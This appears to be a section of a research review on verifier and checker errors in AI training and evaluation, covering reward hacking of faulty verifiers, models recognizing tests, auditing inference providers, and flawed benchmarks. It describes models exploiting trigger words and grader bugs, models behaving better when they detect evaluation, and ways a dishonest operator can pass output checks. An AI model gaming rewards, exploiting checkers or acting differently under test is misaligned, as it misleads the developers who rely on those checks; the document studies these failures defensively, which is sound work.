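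Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. The results for Qwen3-1.7B support this. Randomly accepting half of its wrong answers lowered its final accuracy by 3.4 points, while accepting answers that contained the programming word lowered it by 85 points, although few of its early answers contained the word.

A comparison of two similar faults also supports it. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted wrong answers close to the right value on either side, and another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or consistently too low.

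But the effect also depends on how often the trigger works. When the verifier accepted answers with the programming word only 80 percent of the time, training slowed greatly but did not collapse completely. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the word, and training was almost normal.

The average rewards help to explain this. A model that always uses the word earns 1, 0.8 or 0.5 in the three cases, while a well-trained Qwen that solves the sums honestly earns about 0.86. Under Lv and colleagues' reversals, correct answers earned 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, so no habit could earn more than solving the problems. These averages don't fully explain the result, because honest answers earned only about 0.2 early in training, so the model should still have had an incentive to use a word that worked half the time.

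The false acceptance rate on answers the model can learn to produce is therefore the one that matters, and an average over its old answers can hide it. The quantum theorem for adversarial sources avoids this problem by requiring that every kind of bad copy have a known minimum chance of failing the test.

Random errors aren't always mild either. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers, and Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. A model also can't exploit a trigger it can't find. One small Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, never used the programming word, so the fault had no effect on it.

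Egashira and colleagues planted the verifier faults themselves, so their results don't show how often real verifiers have faults that a model will find. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained a model with the incomplete unit tests of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They report that false acceptances inflated the training reward by about 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 points, and that false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps.

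Model judges have done worse. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In another, 94 percent of the model's outputs became the same short phrase, which the judge accepted.

### Verifiers that get worse as the producer improves

A verifier's error rates can also change when the model has found no trigger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge each other's answers without seeing the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite this study for the finding that verifiers rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers and 17 percent of a strong model's.

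Here, f rises from 0.32 to 0.83. If τ stayed at 0.9, the gap τ − f would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and if the errors were random at these rates, only a weak learning signal would remain. Zhou and colleagues found no clear relation between a question's difficulty and how often judges rejected wrong answers to it, which suggests that f does not rise simply because strong models make their mistakes on harder questions. Difficulty mainly affected how often judges rejected correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter.

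Zhou and colleagues compared fixed models and did not train any of them against a judge, so the fall from 68 to 17 percent does not measure what happens during training. Gupta and Joshi cite some direct measurements. In one experiment, a weak judge scored medical answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, it was wrong on 39 percent early in training and 65 percent later. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but it could not make up for what the rubric left out. When other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts.

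When a system is looking for new results, a verifier's error rates can become a problem even if they stay constant. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyzes a loop in which a model proposes results, a verifier accepts some, and developers retrain the model on them. Suppose a share M of the proposals are new and correct, and the verifier accepts these at rate τ. A share U are wrong, and the verifier accepts these at rate f. The loop then accepts more new correct results than wrong ones only if τM > fU, or f < τM/U.

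With τ = 0.9, M = 10 percent and U = 50 percent, any f below 0.18 is low enough. Once the model has found the easy results and M has fallen to 0.1 percent, f must be below 0.0018. This is a theoretical result about which proposals enter the collection, and Avestimehr and colleagues note that their retraining model doesn't represent the full training of a neural network.

### Producers that recognize tests

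A passed test is evidence about a model's untested outputs only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Drawing the sample from a finished batch ensures this. A company that tests a model before releasing it to the public has no such assurance, because the model may behave better during the tests if it can tell them from real use.

Suppose a model makes errors on 10 percent of the inputs it classifies as real use and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, its error rate on tests is 1 percent, and it has about a 5 percent chance of passing 299 tests without an error. If it recognizes 99 percent, that chance rises to about 74 percent. Its error rate in real use could still be close to 10 percent.

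In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random example of real use. People scored 0.92. The experiment shows that models can often recognize tests when asked to, but not that they look for signs of a test unprompted or behave differently when they find them.

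A score of 0.83 also limits how far the two error rates can differ. If the model's ratings followed two bell curves of equal width, it could recognize 99 percent of tests only by also mistaking about 84 percent of real use for tests. In the example, its error rate would then be 0.1 percent on tests and about 1.6 percent in real use, which is still about 16 times higher. The difference would grow if models became better at recognizing tests.

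Developers can make tests resemble real use more closely, but they can rarely prove that the two are indistinguishable. Checking a random sample of real outputs after the model has produced them avoids the problem, because the outputs were not written for a test. This works only for mistakes that developers can tolerate discovering afterward.

### Mitigations

Most researchers have tested their remedies against only one kind of error. The last row of the table comes from Egashira and colleagues, and the other results are as Gupta and Joshi report them.

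| Mitigation | Kind of error in the experiment | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the training signal for estimated error rates | False rejections that depend on format | A score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 | A similar correction failed on answer keys built from the model's own mistakes |
| Have a small model recheck rejected answers | False rejections by fixed rules | Gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6 percent more time per step | The study does not report how often the small model accepts wrong answers |
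| Retrain the judge on inputs that fooled it | Exploitable false acceptances by a model judge | Average false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42, and eight collapses no longer occurred | A new search found inputs that still fooled the judge 8.75 to 31 percent of the time |
| Repair the worst unit tests | False acceptances by incomplete tests | Repairing 18 sets of tests removed about half of the false acceptances | Covers only the tests that someone audits |
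| Secure the grading environment | Agents that exploit the grader | Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with the same success on tasks | Tested during evaluation, not training |
| Alternate with an exact verifier | Planted false acceptances that cause stalling or collapse | Using it every tenth step mostly prevented stalling, and every second step prevented collapse | The model usually kept producing the trigger |

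The last method is the closest to sampled testing, since an exact verifier checks only some of the training steps. Checking one step in ten can be enough once the faulty verifier accepts everything, because the model then learns nothing from the faulty verifier's steps and all the useful signal comes from the exact verifier. Before that point, a faulty verifier that rewards a harmful habit reinforces it at every step it scores, so the exact verifier has to check steps much more often.

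When a developer can make only a limited number of exact checks, the choice of which problems to check can also matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model learned from its own majority votes instead of an answer key. Providing correct answers for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A random sample works well for estimating an error rate, but it may contain too few of the problems on which the model is learning something wrong.

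Only seven studies in the review tested defenses against exploitable false acceptances during training, each with one task or a few models. None of the mitigations has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error a verifier makes can have people check random samples of the model's current answers throughout training. If the verifier's acceptance rate keeps rising but the share of answers that people judge correct does not, the model is probably learning to satisfy the verifier instead of solving the task.

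## Checking systems whose honest outputs vary from run to run

Even without an answer key, a reviewer can repeat some of a producer's work to check that the producer did what it was paid to do. Suppose the tax office pays a company to run a particular open model on its 1,000 questions. The company could save money by secretly using a smaller model or by storing the agreed model's numbers less precisely. To check, the office can re-run a random sample of the questions on its own copy of the agreed model and compare the answers.

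Checking is difficult because honest runs also differ. If the office knows the *random seed*, the number that determines the model's random choices, it can compare the output with a nearly fixed answer that varies only because of rounding. Without the seed, an honest answer is one random draw from many acceptable ones.

### Why the same computation gives different answers

Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models, the order often depends on how many other requests the chip is handling. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that changing the number of requests shifted the values a model computed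 for a text by up to about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit precision.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny shift in the scores can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and gave 80 different answers. Lim and Yong repeated a run 20 times with the same random seed and got a different text four times. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 hardware and software setups in which a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 percent and the length of its answers by up to 9,000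 tokens.

### Making re-runs exact

One remedy is to remove the variation. *Vosti* (2026) describes software that restricts the GPU to calculation methods whose results don't depend on the other requests, and uses an automated theorem prover to show that selected parts always return identical bits. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text in the usual fast way, re-checks it, and rolls back tokens that don't match. Earlier methods slowed matrix multiplication by about 20 percent and gave identical results only on chips of the same design. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips in software, which works if the checker has enough information about how the operator ran the request.

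When re-runs are exact, the checker can use the zero-failure rule again. An honest company's outputs always match, so a single mismatch proves that something was different. The system in *EigenAI* (2026) relies on this to settle disputes with an equality check. Cankaya adds that accepting approximate matches leaves an operator room to hide messages in the output or run unreported work on the same chips.

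Many services run on mixed hardware and software, however, so a customer who wants to check them today usually has to tolerate small differences.

### Comparing the model's internal numbers

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers inside the model instead of the text. For each token, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Once every 32 tokens, the company saves the positions and values of the 128 largest, because rounding mostly disturbs the small ones. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of about 262,000 for the 32 full lists.

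The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, which is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once. It compares its 128 numbers with the company's. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

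Across different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 differing exponents. At least 67 differed when the company secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when it used another model. Saving the numbers took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking took 81 milliseconds. By comparison, Lim and Yong's sampled cryptographic proofs take the operator of a 70-billion-parameter model nearly 14 hours per inference.

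Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses, but they chose the thresholds after looking at these error counts. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could also be as high as about 0.75 percent, even with no false alarms on 400 clean prompts. They also found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model.

The more serious weakness is that the company can generate the answer with a cheap model, run the promised model over the finished text once, and submit the numbers from that run, which will match. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the company gains little by doing this because it still has to run the promised model. But by their figures, processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so the company could still save much of the computing time.

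### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

To choose a token, a typical sampler takes the model's score for every possible token, adds random noise generated from the seed, and picks the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, repeats this choice.

1. The company and the verifier agree on the model, the settings and the seed, and the company generates its answer.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the company's answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position.
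3. At each position, the verifier adds the same noise and finds the token with the highest total.
4. It records how far the company's token falls below that total. If both chose the same token, the gap is zero. The verifier caps very large gaps.
5. It averages the gaps over many tokens and rejects the company if the average exceeds a threshold set from trusted runs.

The verifier always continues from the company's own text, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. If the company wrote "duty" and the verifier's totals are 12.30 for "duty" and 12.31 for "tax", rounding probably explains the difference, but it would be unlikely to explain a gap of 3.

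Honest runs match the verifier on over 98 percent of tokens, but slightly altered models often match on more than 95 percent, so it takes many tokens to tell them apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap is close to 0 in honest runs and about 0.04 when the company stores the model in 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit model's gap has a standard deviation of 0.21 for a single token. Averaging over ten tokens reduces this to 0.07, which is still large enough to hide the 0.04 difference. Averaging over 300 tokens drawn at random reduces it to 0.012, which is small enough for the difference to show.

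The table shows results for a harder model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs come from more than one kind of GPU. The scores count only thresholds that falsely flag at most 1 percent of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect detection.

| Tokens checked | Model stored in 4-bit numbers | Intermediate results stored in 8-bit numbers | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
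|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The abstract reports a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit storage within 300 tokens, but that score also counts thresholds with many false alarms. The verifier could detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how much noise the sampler adds, only when it used the same hardware and software as the company. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal numbers, as TOPLOC does. It scored 0.985 on 4-bit storage with two tokens, but a company can defeat it with the same trick of processing finished text.

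At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents, but the verdict applies to the batch as a whole, not to each answer in it. If the company uses the 4-bit model for only one request in twenty, the average gap shrinks twentyfold, and the verifier may need up to 400 times as many tokens.

The verifier also needs the model's weights and a company willing to use an agreed seed. Without a seed, the verifier can ask for answers at temperature zero, where the sampler adds no noise, but a dishonest company could run the right model only for those requests. Karvonen and colleagues tried the temperature-zero check on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with 2,000 prompts each. Two services had gaps consistent with the precision they advertised, and the other three had larger gaps. Two of those three were using an older prompt format, which probably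 explains much of the difference and isn't necessarily cheating.

The verifier also has to decide which differences to tolerate. One widely used software library ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with no deliberate changes and produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit storage. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that library from the honest runs in their main analysis because including it would have forced them to tolerate 8-bit storage too.

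### When an honest output is a random draw

Often there is no seed to share, for example because the company keeps the model's weights secret or the work depends on a live web search. A single re-run is then very little evidence of whether the company was honest. Suppose the model answers "deductible" 60 percent of the time and "not deductible" 40 percent. An honest company's answer differs from a re-run 48 percent of the time. A company that never runs the model and always writes "deductible" differs only 40 percent of the time, so it appears more honest on this test. With long answers, even two honest runs almost never match word for word.

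The office can instead ask whether many of the company's answers come from the same distribution as many of its own. Statisticians measure the difference between two distributions by *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that telling identical distributions from ones at least ε apart takes on the order of

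max( n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), n^(1/2)/ε² )

samples, where n is the number of possible outputs. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is about 300 samples for ten possible outputs, 215,000 for a million, and 21.5 million for a billion.

The number of samples needed grows with n, the number of possible outputs, because only repeated outputs help tell the sources apart. In *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues draw two sets of outputs from each source. For each possible output, they add the absolute differences between its counts in sets from different sources and subtract the absolute differences between its counts in sets from the same source. If the sources are identical, the total is zero on average. An output that appears only once across all four sets adds one and subtracts one, so it contributes nothing. *Testing Closeness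 of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes the worst case, in which the two sources produce all the common outputs with the same probabilities and differ only on rare ones. The common outputs then produce most of the repeats and hide the difference.

Lowering the failure probability δ takes comparatively few extra samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the first term grows only with the cube root of ln(1/δ), so lowering δ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent increases that term by 26 percent.

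None of this makes the full test possible for text. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10^255 possible answers of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish that the model would almost never write, but there are still far too many likely ones. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares a simpler feature, the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It tests whether answers from the same source agree more often than answers from different sources.

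This test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for changes such as lower precision and hidden watermarks, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial versions of Llama models, for less than $1 each. At the same false-alarm rate, one or two of the 31 would be flagged by chance.

The simpler feature misses some changes. Suppose the model recommends "drug A, 5 mg" half the time and "drug B, 50 mg" the other half, and a dishonest company swaps the doses. Each word still appears equally often in its position, so no number of samples would reveal the change. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids this problem by recording only which tool a model chooses from a short list. With enough samples, its test can detect any change in those choices, but it ignores everything else the model does.

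A company can also divert only a share ε of requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that the number of queries needed to detect this can grow nearly as 1/ε or as 1/ε². As in quantum verification, the lower number is enough only if a single answer can expose the company.

Without a seed, an adversarial company can also adjust its outputs to pass the test. Karvonen and colleagues tested a check that measures how improbable a company's tokens are, on average, under the promised model. They adjusted the temperature of a lower-precision model until its average matched the expected one, and the check then performed close to chance. Token-DiFR still detected the change because the seed almost completely determines the tokens.

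### Distributions too flat to check

Checking outputs can require an impractical number of samples even when the verifier knows the honest distribution exactly. Some experiments designed to show that quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones ask a device to draw random outcomes from a known distribution. *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"* (Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues, 2018) considers a verifier who knows the probability of every outcome and has unlimited computing power, but sees only the device's outputs. For almost all devices of the kinds studied, the number of outputs needed grows at least as fast as 2^(n/4), where n is the number of particles, a bound that doubles with every four particles added.

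Checking is hard because the distribution is flat, meaning that no outcome has more than a tiny probability. For example, a device might be meant to choose uniformly among 2^100 outcomes but use only a random half of them. An honest device could return any of the same outcomes. The only sign of cheating is that outcomes repeat twice as often, and repeats become likely only after about 2^50 draws, or a million billion. An ordinary computer can easily produce uniform random numbers, so the problem is not caused by the distribution being hard to sample from.

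The quantum tests described earlier avoid this limit because the experimenter chooses the measurements and trusts the instruments. Hangleiter and colleagues suggest similar workarounds, such as letting the verifier choose an input with a hidden pattern that should appear in the outputs.

### Re-running one answer several times

A customer who depends on one particular answer needs a test of that answer, rather than of the whole distribution. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested such a method. The operator first commits to its answer and to the rule for judging it. A challenger then runs the same request k times and measures the distance between each new answer and the committed one. The answer passes if the median distance is at most a set threshold.

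The distance comes from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a small model computes for a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Alimoğlu had Claude Sonnet 5 answer 30 questions from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, three times each. He used half the questions to choose a threshold, 0.608, and the other half to test it. The threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. An earlier version of the experiment seemed to separate the two groups perfectly, partly because he chose and tested the threshold on the same pairs.

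These results are weak evidence about serious attempts to cheat, since few cheats would submit an answer to the wrong question. Alimoğlu therefore had a dishonest operator write confident false answers to the questions asked. With k = 5, 27 of 29 such answers passed. One reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles but was only 0.115 away from a correct re-run, because both texts were about the same battles.

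More re-runs would not help the check reject the fabricated answers. The median distance over k re-runs estimates how far the committed answer typically is from an honest one, and a larger k only makes that estimate more precise. Fabricated answers were typically 0.24 away, well below the 0.608 cutoff, so extra re-runs make the check more likely to accept them. Extra votes have the same effect when a model judge accepts a wrong answer on most calls.

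The single threshold is so loose because it must accept honest answers to the questions on which the model varies most. On a typical question, honest answers were only 0.088 from the re-runs. Alimoğlu therefore tried setting a separate threshold for each execution. Five re-runs give ten pairwise distances, and the threshold is their average plus one standard deviation. If the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is 0.15, so an answer 0.24 away fails but one 0.115 away still passes.

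The table compares this rule with the original threshold and with the best single threshold that also accepted every honest answer. All three use the same five re-runs.

| Committed answer | Threshold 0.608 | Best single threshold, 0.437 | Threshold per execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (accepted) | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Answer to another question (rejected) | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
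| False answer to the same question (rejected) | 2 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answer aimed at the fixed threshold (rejected) | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| False answer aimed at the per-execution rule (rejected) | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The comparison favors the best single threshold, because Alimoğlu picked it after seeing which answers were false. For the last row, the attacker ran the model five times, estimated the threshold, and submitted the closest of four fabrications. It could not know the real threshold, which depends on re-runs made after it had committed to its answer. But in 8 of the 11 cases where it failed, its answer was too far away to pass even by its own estimate, so knowing the real threshold would not have helped. An attacker that submitted only when its chances looked reasonable would have been caught in 6 of 10 cases.

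With more re-runs, the per-execution rule rejects fewer honest answers. Three re-runs give only three distances for estimating the model's normal variation, and the rule rejected 3 of 15 honest answers. With five re-runs it rejected none, and the number of false answers it caught hardly changed.

The experiment is small, and a single independent researcher ran it on one model and one set of questions. Accepting 15 out of 15 answers is compatible with a false-rejection rate of up to 18 percent. Alimoğlu also applied the new rule to stored results instead of building it into the system. The explanation for why more re-runs fail is statistical and applies widely, but the detection rates may not carry over to other tasks.

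Alimoğlu argues that a better measure of distance would not close the gap either, because an attacker can tailor outputs to pass any public rule. That is true for verifying where an output came from. But a measure that compared names and dates would have caught the reversed battles, and the fabrications that still passed would probably do less harm.

### Plausible, genuine and correct

A pass in Alimoğlu's test shows that an honest run could have produced a similar answer, but not that the promised system actually produced this one. TOPLOC has the same limitation, since its numbers show only that the promised model could have processed the text. Token-DiFR comes closer to showing that the promised model produced the output, because that model has almost only one possible output when the seed is fixed. A company that found this output some other way would still have delivered what the customer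 paid for.

When outputs are random draws, proving where they came from requires evidence from the machine that produced them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software it ran, because simple output comparisons fail. The customer then has to trust the chip and its maker.

An answer of proven origin may still be wrong. If the model has learned an outdated tax rate, an honest company will return the wrong answer, and every re-run will give the same one. Because the re-runs barely differ, the per-execution rule is strictest in this case and would reject a company that had an accountant correct the figure.

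Where an answer came from matters less when the customer can check it directly. Hangleiter and colleagues cite Shor's algorithm, which uses a quantum computer to find the factors of a large number. The outcomes of its quantum step are too spread out to certify from samples, but anyone can multiply the factors and see whether they give the original number.

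## Audits of the checkers in use

A customer who checks an answer directly still depends on the checker. Researchers and companies have audited several kinds of checker in use and found that some mostly reject good work while others mostly accept bad work.

### Comparing answers with a key

Programs that grade mathematics usually extract the final answer from a model's text and compare it with a reference answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026), an independent researcher, tested four of these programs without anyone having to label outputs. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was an error. The programs accepted 95.2, 87.3, 79.9 and 53.8 percent of the rewrites.

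The two lowest figures come from two settings of the same software library, and these settings gave different results on about half of the rewrites. In the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the wrongful rejections. The program that scored 87.3 percent never rejected a rewrite it could read, but it crashed or gave no verdict on the other 12.7 percent.

That program was also the only checker to accept wrong answers when Xin changed whole-number answers by one. It tolerates a difference of 0.01 percent, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Its false acceptance rate on these errors averaged 16 percent, but it rejected every error for answers below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up.

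The comparison between programs is inexact. Xin describes the inputs as identical but scored each program only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle, which left between 22,953 and 31,266 rewrites per program. Xin also made up 2,000 of the reference answers. Without them, the range is 57.5 to 88.3 percent and a different program comes first, although Xin reports that the order stays the same. The rates are also a poor guide to any particular model's score, since a model that never ends its answer with a full stop loses no points when a program mishandles full stops.

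Audits of real model answers also found checkers rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers accepted 86 to 93 percent of correct mathematics answers on average, and at least 99 percent of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions, they accepted only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. In another audit, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The share of correct answers that the checker rejected could be much lower. If about 86 percent of a model's answers are correct, a checker that rejects every wrong answer and one in ten correct answers would produce the same figure.

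Model judges tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. Some judges do much better. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a judge that sees the reference answer on 114 cases constructed from MATH-500. Its only error was accepting an empty answer. But only 48 of the cases were correct answers, so its false rejection rate could be as high as about 6 percent.

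### Unit tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems, each with tests from the developers who originally fixed it. The model doesn't see these tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many such problems remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent).

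In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the description. For example, one set of tests covered three faults when the description covered only one.

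The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems audited, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model fail, so they are more common among these problems than in the full benchmark. For all 500 problems, the audit shows only that at least 16.4 percent have serious flaws, because nobody reviewed the other 362.

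The selection also makes it harder to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because models usually pass them. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack designed to look for such tests. For 28.5 percent of the sampled SWE-bench Verified problems, the attacker found a repair known to be wrong that passed the tests.

A model can also pass flawed tests by remembering details from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems without such knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6 percent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room to measure progress.

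OpenAI had recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro, but in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. That would be about 220 of the 731 tasks in the public set, based on the size given in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that tasks taken from real projects were too strict, too vague or misleading, and that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement.

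Auditors can make mistakes too, especially if they use a second program as the standard. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, in which the original tests accepted 15.3 percent of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. When the researchers inspected such cases, only about half of the programs were wrong.

### Checkers that models write

Developers increasingly ask AI agents to write the checkers as well. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and had them write a program to judge solutions to each task. The tasks involved calling software tools, changing the state of a simulated service such as a bank, or repairing code. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

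Every model's checkers were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. Across models, τ ranged from 0.21 to 0.70 and f from 0.04 to 0.21, with checker crashes counted in f. GPT-6 Astra had the highest discrimination gap, the benchmark's main score, at 62.1 percentage points.

These averages combine very different checkers. In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed for nine models, 87.9 to 96.0 percent of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate batch of checkers by GPT-6 Astra, about a third rejected everything, while the rest rejected only about 3 percent of correct solutions, with each task weighted equally. Checkers that reject everything also improve the average f, because they never accept a wrong solution.

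A developer can detect a checker that rejects correct solutions by running it on one solution known to be correct. The agents often failed to do this. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query, and the checker rejected all nine correct solutions because they used that query. The agent's own trial solution didn't use the query, and the trial never finished because the agent had used up its allowance for running code.

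Testing one correct solution doesn't show that the checker accepts others. Some agents confirmed that their checkers accepted a repair in one file, but those checkers rejected equally valid repairs elsewhere. Developers also need test solutions that differ in every way the task allows.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on a narrower task, in which a model wrote programs to check proposed counterexamples to false mathematical statements. One of the researchers reviewed 177 verdicts and agreed with 97.7 percent, judging two of the 101 accepted counterexamples wrong and two of the 76 rejected ones right. The test included only statements whose programs had accepted a known counterexample, which excluded programs that reject everything. The reviewer was not independent, and the sample is small enough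 that the true share of wrong acceptances could be as high as about 6 percent.

Checkers written by people also had serious faults. Before testing the models, Yin and colleagues audited the existing checkers for 267 tasks and dropped 45 of the tasks because of confirmed faults. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

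Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof. The kernel should never accept an invalid proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such mismatches in five collections of problems that developers use to test AI provers.

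Many errors come from conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without warning. In other cases, the translator left out a condition or wrote contradictory conditions, from which any conclusion can be proved.

Automated checks produced 4,833 findings in 13 versions of the five collections, which contain 10,318 problems in total. These totals don't give the share of problems that are wrong, because several versions contain the same problems, one problem can cause several findings, and many findings are only warnings. Lean itself confirmed 398 of the findings, for example by proving that a statement was false. Half of these confirmed defects are of one type in one collection, ProverBench, where the files contain assumptions that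 a prover could cite instead of proving anything.

Errors in the statements can move a prover's score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers solved none of them, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. The AI system Aristotle "solved" a research problem, Problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was easier than the question Erdős had meant to ask.

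Provers can also exploit faults in the software around the kernel. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a complete proof, and at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, some with formal proofs and some without. For a manuscript with a formal proof, reviewers need to confirm that the software checked it properly, then compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the text. For the others, they have to check the argument itself. Reviewers should sample the two groups separately, because an error rate measured on one is not evidence about the other.

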